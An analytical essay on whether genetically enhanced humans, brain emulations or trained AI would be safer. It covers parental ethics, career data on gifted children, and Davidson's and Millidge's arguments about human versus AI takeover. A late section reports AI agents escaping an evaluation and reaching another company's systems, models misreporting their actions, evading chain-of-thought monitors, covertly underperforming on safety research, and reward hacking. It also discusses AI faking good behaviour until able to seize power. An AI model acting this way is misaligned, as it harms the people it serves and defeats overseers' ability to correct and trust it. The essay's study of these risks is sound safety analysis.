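Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in ability. That corresponds to an IQ of 205, or 105 points above average, whereas elsewhere he discusses gains of 30 or 50 points. He hopes these people will find the ideas needed to make AI safe. Yet in *New cause area*, a forum post from March 2026, he says the children "can and should do what they want".

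He tries to reconcile the two by separating his motive from his aims. He is motivated by reducing the danger from AI, but his aim is to give parents safe ways to have healthy, happy and capable children. He wants this to be worth doing even for someone who never worries about AI. Otherwise, he fears, a supposed benefit to humanity could become an excuse for coercing people. He would also oppose refining any genetic predictor of obedience, which would be the obvious way to produce children who carried out the project's goals. But this separation protects a child only if her parents respect it too, and a mother who has read the same arguments may tell her daughter that she was born to reduce the danger from AI.

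### The wait to find out

A commenter on the post estimated that an enhanced child would begin work as a researcher at age 20–25. Benson-Tilsen suggested 15–20, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. The technique would have to be developed first, and one guess in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* was that this would take five to ten years and $200 million to $1 billion. A sceptic expected about 50 years in total, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes.

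Programmes for gifted children involve the same delay. Taiwan's first preschool programme for gifted children opened in 2003, and *A Retrospective Study of the Career Decision-Making of Young Adults* looked at its pupils' careers about 20 years later. If clinics helped parents have 1,000 enhanced children a year, about 20,000 would be born before the first group turned 20. By then it would be too late for the first group's career choices to guide how most of the others were raised.

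If AI more capable than humans arrives within 15 years, the first enhanced children will still be at school. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be very confident of that timeline, and that a pause in AI development could also give more time. He guesses that having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of catastrophe by about a percentage point.

### What parents owe a child they designed

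The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that children have a right to an open future. Some of their rights are held in trust, meaning that children can't use these rights yet but adults can destroy them in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a commentary on the essay, repeats his example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk when she grows up. On this view, parents should act as trustees and send their child into adulthood with as many options as possible.

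Opponents of cloning and genetic engineering often appeal to Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, but *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* points out that people disagree about how such interventions threaten that right. Cutting off a child's legs would violate it, but raising her intelligence is not much like that. Options are also hard to count, and every upbringing closes some of them. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day won't become a champion swimmer. Feinberg thought that parents who have to favour some options should follow the child's own natural tendencies. But if they selected her genes for mathematical talent, following her tendencies means favouring the talent they chose.

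Jürgen Habermas objects to the relationship between the designer and the designed. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that a teenager can criticise her upbringing and demand an answer from her parents, but can't contest a genome they chose for her in the same way. If she dislikes their plan for her, part of it will still be in her body. Habermas fears that she may then stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her, since she can never do the same to them. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can assume that she would agree.

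This objection doesn't require her to be worse off. If her parents chose her from ten embryos, she can't say she would have been freer without their choice, because a brother or sister would have been born in her place. She could still resent being chosen for a task.

A common reply is that all parents shape their children. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Gene Editing Frequently Asked Questions* cites choosing a partner, a private school and music lessons as examples. The group accepts that parents rightly have a great deal of control, but considers selecting a child's traits in advance to be different. Scientific American's *Gene Editing Humans* mentions the philosopher Michael Sandel's worry that control over children's genomes could lead to "hyperagency", roughly an excessive drive to master what we used to accept as given. Sandel agrees that genetic enhancement resembles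 pushy parenting, but sees this as a reason to criticise pushy parents too.

Habermas's contrast between upbringing, which a child can contest, and chosen genes, which she can't, seems too sharp. People can't contest having learned English first, or easily undo being told at four that unbelievers go to hell. They can't contest genes they got by chance either, and variants that make algebra easier don't oblige anyone to do algebra. A child is more likely to feel bound by her parents' expectations and by how they treat her if she disappoints them.

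Another reply is that ability widens choice. The psychologist Camilla Benbow says, in an account from the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, that the mathematically gifted people she studied used their abilities to gain resources, which gave them choices. Habermas doubts that parents can know which gifts will help. An excellent memory, for example, can torment someone who needs to forget. His doubt is reasonable for abilities no human has had, but less so for a gain of 30 points, because many people already have that much ability and few seem to wish they had less.

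### A child raised to solve one problem

Suppose a couple give their daughter 50 extra IQ points because they want her to make AI safe. Her genes wouldn't stop her from becoming a judge, a surgeon or a composer, but her upbringing might. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that an Amish child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. A girl who spent her childhood on mathematics and talk of AI would have a similar complaint, even if she had been taught very advanced mathematics.

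Suppose an enhanced child tells her parents at 18 that she wants to study coral reefs. They reply that everyone may die if nobody solves the problem they had her enhanced to work on. If they are right, she has a strong moral reason to help, because of the emergency and what she can do about it. An equally clever neighbour whose parents had no plans for him has the same reason, so her parents' purpose adds nothing to her duty.

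Pressure might also produce bad researchers. Someone told since childhood that she exists to do a job may do it resentfully, or stay in it after she has stopped believing in it, and either would make her harder to trust with something dangerous.

One commenter suggested developing enhancements for adults, who could choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen would welcome this, but he considers the known possibilities speculative and some dangerous. Researchers can already observe people who carry different genes, but the first person to try a new brain drug would have no such evidence.

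### What very able children have gone on to do

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971. It was designed to last 50 years and, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, includes more than 5,000 people. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) reported on 1,650 of them, whom the study had identified at 13 as being in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, some of them had reached prominent positions:

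| Position | Share | Number of people, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured at a major research university | 4.1% | 68 |
| Top executive at a well-known or Fortune 500 company | 2.3% | 38 |
| Lawyer at a major firm or organisation | 2.4% | 40 |

Together the participants had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, secured 681 patents and won $358 million in grants, far more than one would expect of people in general. Even so, at least 91% of the participants were in none of the three groups in the table.

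A gain of 50 IQ points would take an average child closer to the level of the 380 people whom Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) followed in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*. These people had scored in the top 0.01% before they were 13, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156 or more. By their mid-thirties, they had done about as well as a comparison group of 586 graduate students. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that students identified in such talent searches earned PhDs at about 50 times the general rate.

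*What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?* notes vast differences among precocious young people in what they felt passionate about and how driven they were. Their interests varied much more than their ability. Those much better at mathematics than with words tended towards mathematics, engineering and physical science, while those much better with words tended towards the humanities, law and social science. Parents who selected mainly for mathematical ability might therefore get more children who were interested in AI, but the pattern doesn't indicate which side of the field they would join.

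These people also differ from the children a project would produce. Nobody selected their genes for a purpose or raised them to believe that humanity depended on them, so the studies can't show how well such an upbringing would work.

### How far children keep their parents' convictions

Studies of religion and politics provide some evidence of how often children share their parents' views. In 2019 the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers and one parent of each. Among parents who were Republican or leaned Republican, 81% had a teenager who did too, compared with 89% for Democrats. About 80% of evangelical parents had an evangelical teenager.

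Agreement is lower among adults. In a separate Pew survey, 79% of Americans raised by two Protestants were still Protestant, and 62% of those raised by two Catholics were still Catholic. Christopher Ojeda and Peter Hatemi (2015) found that more than half of American children either misperceived their parents' party or rejected it. Some children who seem to reject their parents' party may therefore think they have adopted it.

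Parents who press their views harder may not influence their children for long. Elias Dinas (2014) found that children from highly political homes were more likely to adopt their parents' views at first, but also more likely to abandon them as young adults. He thinks this is because these children stay interested in politics, so they have more discussions that might change their minds after they leave home. A girl whose parents talked constantly about AI might similarly stay fascinated by it at university but stop believing that it was dangerous.

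Even the higher figures probably exaggerate what a project could expect. Most Americans lean towards one of two parties, so many families would agree by chance. A child can also share her parents' beliefs without devoting her career to those beliefs. For example, most people who are raised Catholic and remain devout don't become priests or nuns.

### Why the children might build AI

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists possible reasons that enhanced people might go into AI research, contrary to his hopes. Very clever people may prefer technical, ambitious work that is full of puzzles and can be done largely alone. Much AI research fits this description, and it also offers money and status. It has kept attracting people despite many public warnings. Companies might deliberately recruit enhanced people. Some enhanced people might also become selfish or reckless if others persecuted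 them for how they were born.

Extra intelligence may also help less with making AI safe than with making it more capable. Someone building a more capable system can try many ideas and see at once which ones work. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important safety problems mostly won't appear until much more capable systems exist, so safety researchers learn less from experiments. Safety work is also harder to divide among many people and depends more on patience and humility, which IQ doesn't measure.

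The commenter who observed that millions of very clever people ignore the dangers of AI first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Another reader objected that this applied the average IQ of rich, healthy countries to the whole world, and the commenter then gave revised estimates ranging from one million to 7.5 million. The correction barely affects the argument, because even if there are only a million such people, almost none of them work on the problem.

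Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgment, like the ability to solve deep philosophical problems, requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits can achieve much more if they are also cleverer. People who lack them need a lot of extra intelligence to compensate, as well as the right ideas around them. This explains why so few clever people help today, but it also implies that most enhanced children wouldn't help either. If one person in 200 has the other traits, 1,000 enhanced children would include about five who have them.

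His case in part 1, written as tsvibt, doesn't require anyone to direct the children. He points out that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. He also gives more specific reasons:

- If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI.
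- Some clever children may turn to AI because they were bullied or had no equals to work with, and more company might change that. He doesn't know whether this accounts for 4% of cases or 40%.
- Cleverer builders would find it easier to see the danger, and they would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were plainly cleverer than they were.

The argument from coincidence is the weakest, and part 2 suggests an answer to it. Society's controls on dangerous technology have adapted to people's present abilities, so a rapid change in those abilities might weaken the controls even if today's level of intelligence isn't ideal. The point about cleverer builders is more promising, but Benson-Tilsen concedes that very clever people can also deceive themselves, which is easier when the work pays well.

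### An illustration with 1,000 children

The numbers here are invented. Suppose each child who works on AI safety reduces the danger by one point, each who builds more capable AI increases it by one point, and each who does something else reduces it by 0.05 points, through cures, better government and the other general benefits that Benson-Tilsen expects. The net benefit is

safety researchers − builders + 0.05 × everyone else

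| Children who enter AI | 10% of them choose safety | 30% choose safety | 50% choose safety | 70% choose safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +16 | +32 | +48 | +64 |
| 200 | −120 | −40 | +40 | +120 |
| 500 | −375 | −175 | +25 | +225 |

If only 40 enter AI, the other 960 do enough good to keep the total positive whatever the 40 choose. If 200 enter, the total is positive only when more than 40% of them choose safety, and if 500 enter, the threshold is 47.5%. Benson-Tilsen says far more research goes into making AI capable than into aligning it, so if the children divided as today's researchers do, the result would be towards the left of the table.

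The result also depends heavily on how much harm each builder does. If each one did twice as much harm as a safety researcher did good, the threshold for 200 entrants would rise to 60%. But if companies could easily have hired someone else, an extra builder might add only a tenth of a point, and the total for 200 entrants would be positive even if all of them were builders. The scoring also adds contributions together, although a single child might solve the whole problem or make the discovery that leads to disaster.

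Parents who encourage every clever child to go into AI increase the number of entrants, which moves the group down the table. If 30% of entrants choose safety, going from 40 entrants to 500 changes the total from +32 to −175. Unless parents can also influence whether their children work on safety, they might reduce the danger more by letting them choose other work, such as studying coral reefs.

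## Whether human-derived minds are safer than trained AI

If enhanced children choose to work on coral reefs instead of AI safety, someone or something else has to do the safety work, and AI companies already give some of it to AI systems. So doubts about human-derived minds are a reason not to use them only if trained AI would be more trustworthy. For example, whether to give great power to a person with a 5% chance of abusing it depends on whether the AI alternative has a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

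### What people and AI systems get rewarded for

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) compares AI systems seizing control of the world with a person or small group doing so with the help of AI. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note. He has ordinary people in mind, but enhanced people would share the history he worries about.

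Natural selection often favored people who were selfish or cruel when they could get away with it. People still benefit from selfishness during their own lives, because nobody can watch them all the time or see their thoughts. AI systems also learn from text full of human malice, but companies then train them with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and highly rated answers become more likely. Davidson says that at this stage companies reward models only for appearing nice and helpful, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors a child. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

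Maarten Boudry, quoted by a commenter on an essay by Hanson, makes a similar comparison with dogs. Breeders favoured friendly dogs and got rid of those that attacked people, so dogs became meek. Boudry thinks AI is still at this stage of domestication, since people decide which systems to develop and release. But a very capable AI, unlike a dog, might work out what its developers want to see and fake it. Davidson concedes that as AI becomes superhuman, people may increasingly reward it for tricking them into thinking its work is better than it is.

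His largest caveat is that he expects future systems to spend most of their training on tasks that software scores automatically, such as programming and AI research. Training on these scores would favour drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and leaving out anything the task doesn't need. If an AI with such drives took over, it might use the future for something almost worthless to people. As a partial remedy, he suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treated them.

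### Average values and the values of those who seize power

Davidson compares the humans who would seize power with the AIs that would, because even if AI is nicer on average, an average AI might never seize power. People know roughly how much human values vary, and most people like friendship, games and love. People know much less about the values of future AI, so the range of possibilities is wider.

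Suppose we score values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Only minds that score below −1 would seize power. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the minds below a threshold *t* have an average score of

μ − σ × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − μ)/σ

φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*. For both groups *z* is −1, so 16% of each group falls below the threshold and the ratio φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) is about 1.53. Humans who seize power average −1.5 and AIs that do average −2.1, even though AIs as a whole are better on average.

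The result depends on how widely AI values vary:

| Standard deviation of AI values | AIs that would seize power | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1.4 |
| 1.25 | 5% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 16% | −2.1 |
| 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

With a standard deviation of 1.25, the AIs that seized power would be no worse than the humans who did, and a given AI would be about a third as likely as a given human to try. But the standard deviation is the number people know least about.

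Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are, so a threshold for good values is not quite the right test. The doctor who released her drug without approval had excellent goals but too little of this respect. An AI takeover would show that companies had failed to train AI to accept correction, but it would be much weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

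To see how much this matters, suppose that the 16% of each group with the least restraint seize power, and that restraint has a correlation of ρ with good values. With the same means and standard deviations as before, the humans who seize power average −1.53ρ and the AIs 1 − 3.05ρ:

| Correlation of restraint with good values | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
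| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

If the correlation is the same in both groups and below about 0.66, AI does better. The correlation could also be higher among humans, because Davidson expects people who seize power for themselves to be unusually narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful, although a ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people.

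He has two more reasons for preferring AI. He doubts that its goals would be alien, because he thinks humans and AI learn similar concepts. He also expects that an AI capable of taking over would be too competent to make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. He admits that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid these mistakes too.

### Objections to Davidson

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy, because even an AI that escaped control might then have fairly good values. The commenter thought Davidson was wrong if alignment is hard, because the AI's values could then be almost anything, and many possible goals leave no room for people. The commenter expected alignment to get harder as companies relied more on training that rewards results.

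Another commenter denied that good behaviour in training is evidence of good values. A capable enough AI would do what earned rewards until it had a chance to take over, regardless of its goals, so training couldn't distinguish good goals from bad ones. A clever and dishonest person could fool examiners in the same way, but the examiners would at least know how common such people are, while nobody has comparable figures for AI.

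Others argued about whether a model that acts nice is nice. One compared a chatbot to an alien that has learned that people will kill it if it isn't polite. Another replied by asking whether there was any evidence that a chatbot would turn nasty if fooled into believing it had taken over the world. A third said that a mind that plays the same role in every relevant situation has become what it plays. That seems right, but no test can include every relevant situation, and the situation that matters might be one where the model has real power.

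The best argument for preferring a human ruler to an AI was that people would probably survive, because most of what humans want beyond physical comfort involves other humans, whether love or submission. An opponent replied that a tyrant might find AI companions just as satisfying and replace everyone with them. Another commenter thought the world could recover more easily from a human ruler, who can die or change his mind. This reason is weaker for an emulated ruler, who would not age.

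### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Davidson wrote in January 2025 that current AI systems were humble, cooperative and kind. Since then, companies have made much more use of *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have behaved badly.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes them as trying to complete their assignment. Their behavior looks more like the drive to complete tasks, which Davidson expected automatic scoring to produce, than like malice.

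In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the company will track new ways that models act without authorisation or coordinate with one another.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while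 keeping it within its limits, so the persistence that makes an agent useful may also lead it to exceed its authority.

But OpenAI was able to withhold the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause and train the same base model to behave better. No clinic could do this with an enhanced adult who turned out to be deceptive.

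A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That weakens Davidson's argument that companies can watch what AI is thinking.

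OpenAI also found that a trained model did worse on tasks presented as safety research, the work that enhanced researchers are supposed to do. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others, usually without writing down any decision to do worse. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic and suggested that the model might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, a project that relied on this model for safety research would get worse work without being told.

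AI systems also differ greatly. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan of *reward hacking*, in which a model pursues a high score without doing the actual task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is only one behaviour, and GPT-6.2 Astra often seems to detect when it is being tested. Still, the range supports Davidson's assumption that AI values could vary widely.

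This evidence makes it harder to assume that AI is more honest or restrained than the average person, but it gives much less reason to expect AI to be sadistic or vengeful. People don't set a high standard either. In Bendahan's experiment with student leaders, most of those who had the most power used it to enrich themselves at their followers' expense.

### Millidge on inspecting and correcting people

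Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, argues that people would be harder to align than AI even if they started out no worse. He imagines a programme in which laboratories grow eggs and sperm, select among millions of embryos and raise the best in artificial wombs, perhaps producing people with IQs of 300 or more. At roughly $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children, about as many as are born in China each year. He thinks the technology is 15–30 years away and that the children would need another 20 years to grow up. Allowing some time for them to solve the problems, he expects the whole process to take at least 40–50 years.

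In his view, people already have the faults that AI researchers fear. They have selfish drives, some of them are skilled at scheming, and power tends to corrupt them. Engineers would also have fewer ways to find and fix these faults than they have with AI. Millidge compares biological people with AI, but most of his points also help to show where an emulation would stand:

| | Enhanced person | Emulation | Trained AI |
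|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Mostly unknown | Engineers know every part, but perhaps not what it does | Engineers know the design and training, but only some of what it has learned |
| Reading its thoughts | Scanners do this badly, and she notices them | Engineers can record everything without her noticing | Engineers can record everything without its noticing |
| What it learns from | Family, school and whatever she finds for herself | A human life before the scan, then whatever engineers allow | Data and tasks that engineers choose |
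| Undoing a bad change | Usually impossible | Engineers can restore a saved state | Engineers can restore a saved state |
| Differences between individuals | Every person is different | Copies start out identical | Copies are identical |

Emulation would therefore give engineers much of the control they have over AI. Millidge thinks this means the biological route makes sense in few futures. If neuroscientists learned to read and restore brains well enough to check enhanced people, they could probably also upload people or build brain-like AI.

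His last point, about differences between individuals, can favour either side. Suppose a project enhances 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous. About ten of them should turn out dangerous, and at least one almost certainly will. If the project instead runs 1,000 copies of an AI that has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 99% chance that no copy is dangerous and a 1% chance that they all are. The AI is safer if a single dangerous mind could cause a catastrophe, but the people are safer if the other 990 could stop the ten.

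Millidge also disputes that human values need a human brain. He thinks the values people most want AI to have, such as fairness and concern for strangers, are mainly cultural and passed on through language, so a language model can learn them from text. This is a good reason to expect AI to understand human morality but a weaker reason to expect AI to care about it, since a con man can understand honesty and still deceive people.

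### An answer to Millidge

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge by a writer who posts as KH, lists advantages of the human route without weighing them against those of AI. Its first argument is that small changes in how a mind is built tend to cause only small changes in its values. People who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values, so slightly different people in slightly different societies should too. An AI differs from us far more, in its structure and in how it learns.

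The Parkinson's drugs are a counterexample to the general claim, since a change in dopamine signalling turned some careful people into gamblers. But the argument is stronger for modest genetic enhancement, because children in every generation inherit new combinations of common genetic variants, and most of them grow up with recognisably human values.

KH's other arguments are about society and biology. Enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, so no single company would control them. They would need the same air and food as everyone else. Because they would be expensive to raise, employers would still need ordinary workers. Many laws would protect both enhanced and ordinary people, and governments would have decades to respond. Biology would also limit how far enhancement could go, because brains can't grow much larger and the gene pool has a limited number of variants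 that raise intelligence.

KH and Millidge draw opposite conclusions from the fact that experiments on people are slow and often immoral. For Millidge, this means that researchers would take 20 years to find out how a change had affected someone's character, while for KH it means that abilities would rise slowly enough for other people to keep up. KH's point matters more if a society can manage enhanced people without knowing exactly how their brains work, but Millidge's matters more if it needs to detect a hidden plot before anyone acts.

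A commenter on KH's post said it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, though 10% would be a bit high. The psychopaths would want AI to be safe, since a rogue AI would threaten them too. AI is different because it is easy to change and copy, and one careless company could produce a system that overpowered everyone.

KH and Millidge are partly arguing about different people. KH's case for similar values rests on people who have changed only somewhat, while Millidge considers radically enhanced people with IQs of 300. Someone could consistently trust the first group more than AI and the second group less.

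### What a project owes a mind it distrusts

Millidge asks what anyone could do if 10% of a group of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Executing them, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing them would all be dreadful. Most people, however, have little objection to shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI, though Millidge wonders whether most people are wrong about this.

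It would be even harder to act before a plot came to light. Suppose 100 of 1,000 enhanced adults are dangerous, and a test correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 dangerous people and 45 harmless ones, none of whom had yet done anything. A decent society couldn't lock up all 125, though it could refuse them certain jobs. That would still be unfair to the 45 harmless people, but it would harm them much less.

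An emulated person would have the same claim to fair treatment, even though engineers could pause, edit or delete her as easily as they could an AI. A project could therefore use much of the extra control in the table only if it were willing to do things to her that it wouldn't do to a biological person. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* expected horrors in a world of uploaded people even without stronger AI, because "data can't defend itself", and noted that humans created factory farms with the intelligence they already have. People might also owe something to trained AI, but nobody knows whether any existing system can suffer.

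### Hanson's view that all descendants drift

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that fear of AI is largely fear of changed descendants. He says human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, which he expects to change more than 50 times faster within a century or so. Even without AI, he argues, our descendants would soon have very different values, and some of us might live long enough to come into conflict with them.

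He makes the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If knowing how a mind was trained tells us almost nothing about what it will want once it is powerful, he says, the same should apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, and we would have to expect them to kill us too. He thinks the argument proves too much, because people can predict something about a mind from its history and can keep influencing it by rewarding good behaviour.

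A commenter on the essay agreed that some surprising tastes were predictable, since a creature that evolved to seek sugar will probably like anything that tastes enough like it. Another replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in this way. This uncertainty applies to both enhanced people and AI, but engineers who start from a human brain would have thousands of years of human behaviour to guide them.

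Hanson anticipates the reply that AI would change faster than people. He asks why clock time should matter, rather than how much the minds experience. Clock time matters to the people who have to live alongside these minds, who may have no time to object if fast minds change within months.

*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* also objects that earlier humans wouldn't endorse such drift. People may be unable to guarantee what their descendants will value, but that is no reason to accept being killed by AI in the next decade. Hanson is right that a human origin doesn't prevent drift. But if drift is a serious danger for all descendants, that is a reason to slow it in human-derived minds too, not to worry less about AI.

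### Minds between an emulation and an AI

Some minds would be partly human-derived and partly trained. Engineers might copy as much of a person's brain as they could scan, then train software to supply the missing parts until the result behaved like that person. *Biological superintelligence* lists coarse brain simulations among the technologies that could avoid the alignment problem entirely. But they would avoid it only if they were accurate enough to preserve someone's values, and the essay requires them to reproduce only enough of the brain's structure to produce intelligent behaviour.

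The trained parts could hide what the copied parts had lost. Suppose a scan misses the chemistry that made the woman feel for a crying friend. Training could still teach the software to say the right things, because her recorded conversations would contain them. But nobody would know whether it would help the friend if helping required a sacrifice. The more the mind's behaviour comes from the trained parts, the more reason there is to treat the whole mind as an AI.

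Engineers could also train an AI to imitate one person's words and decisions without emulating the person's brain. Suppose the AI matches a woman in 99% of 10,000 recorded decisions, and only one decision in 100,000 gives her an opportunity to gain great power over others. The records would have a 90% chance of containing no such decision, so examiners would learn almost nothing from the 99% score about how the AI would use power.

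One supporter of this approach hopes that if an AI failed in unfamiliar situations to imitate a person's values, it would also fail to imitate their abilities, and so be less dangerous. A critic doubts that imitation will extend reliably to unfamiliar situations, because generalizing to them has long been a notorious problem in machine learning. Relying on the supporter's hope is also risky if the AI has other sources of ability. A language model that already knows chemistry doesn't need to learn it from the person, so it could get their values wrong and still be good at chemistry.

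But unlike a destructive brain scan, imitation lets the original person stay alive and judge the result. The supporter suggests running a copy for only 20 seconds at a time to predict whether someone will soon regret a step in her reasoning. She could ignore a bad prediction, so the copy wouldn't need to be trustworthy enough to act alone.

### Where the human is the safer choice

Modestly enhanced people are probably safer than AI systems of similar or greater ability. They would remain similar to people we already know, they couldn't copy themselves, and colleagues and courts could restrain them without reading their minds. The tools Millidge says are missing matter least for this group. The main weakness of this option is timing, because enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up and companies are building more capable AI now. Enhanced people could replace trained AI in the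 most dangerous work only if AI development slowed greatly.

There is no good general reason to expect a radically enhanced human to be safer than a trained AI. She would start with human values, which is an advantage, but the procedure might change them in ways that neither she nor her examiners could detect. Engineers couldn't restore her old brain if that happened. A project could reasonably prefer a well-tested AI for a narrow task, because it could at least withdraw the AI if something went wrong.

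A faithful emulation of a well-chosen person might be safer than either. It would start with values from a range people already know, and engineers could test it far more thoroughly than a biological person. This advantage would be most likely to hold for a few emulations running near human speed, with rights that their owners had to respect. A million fast copies of an ambitious founder would combine the human motives that worry Davidson with the speed and easy copying that make AI dangerous. In that case, an AI might be safer.
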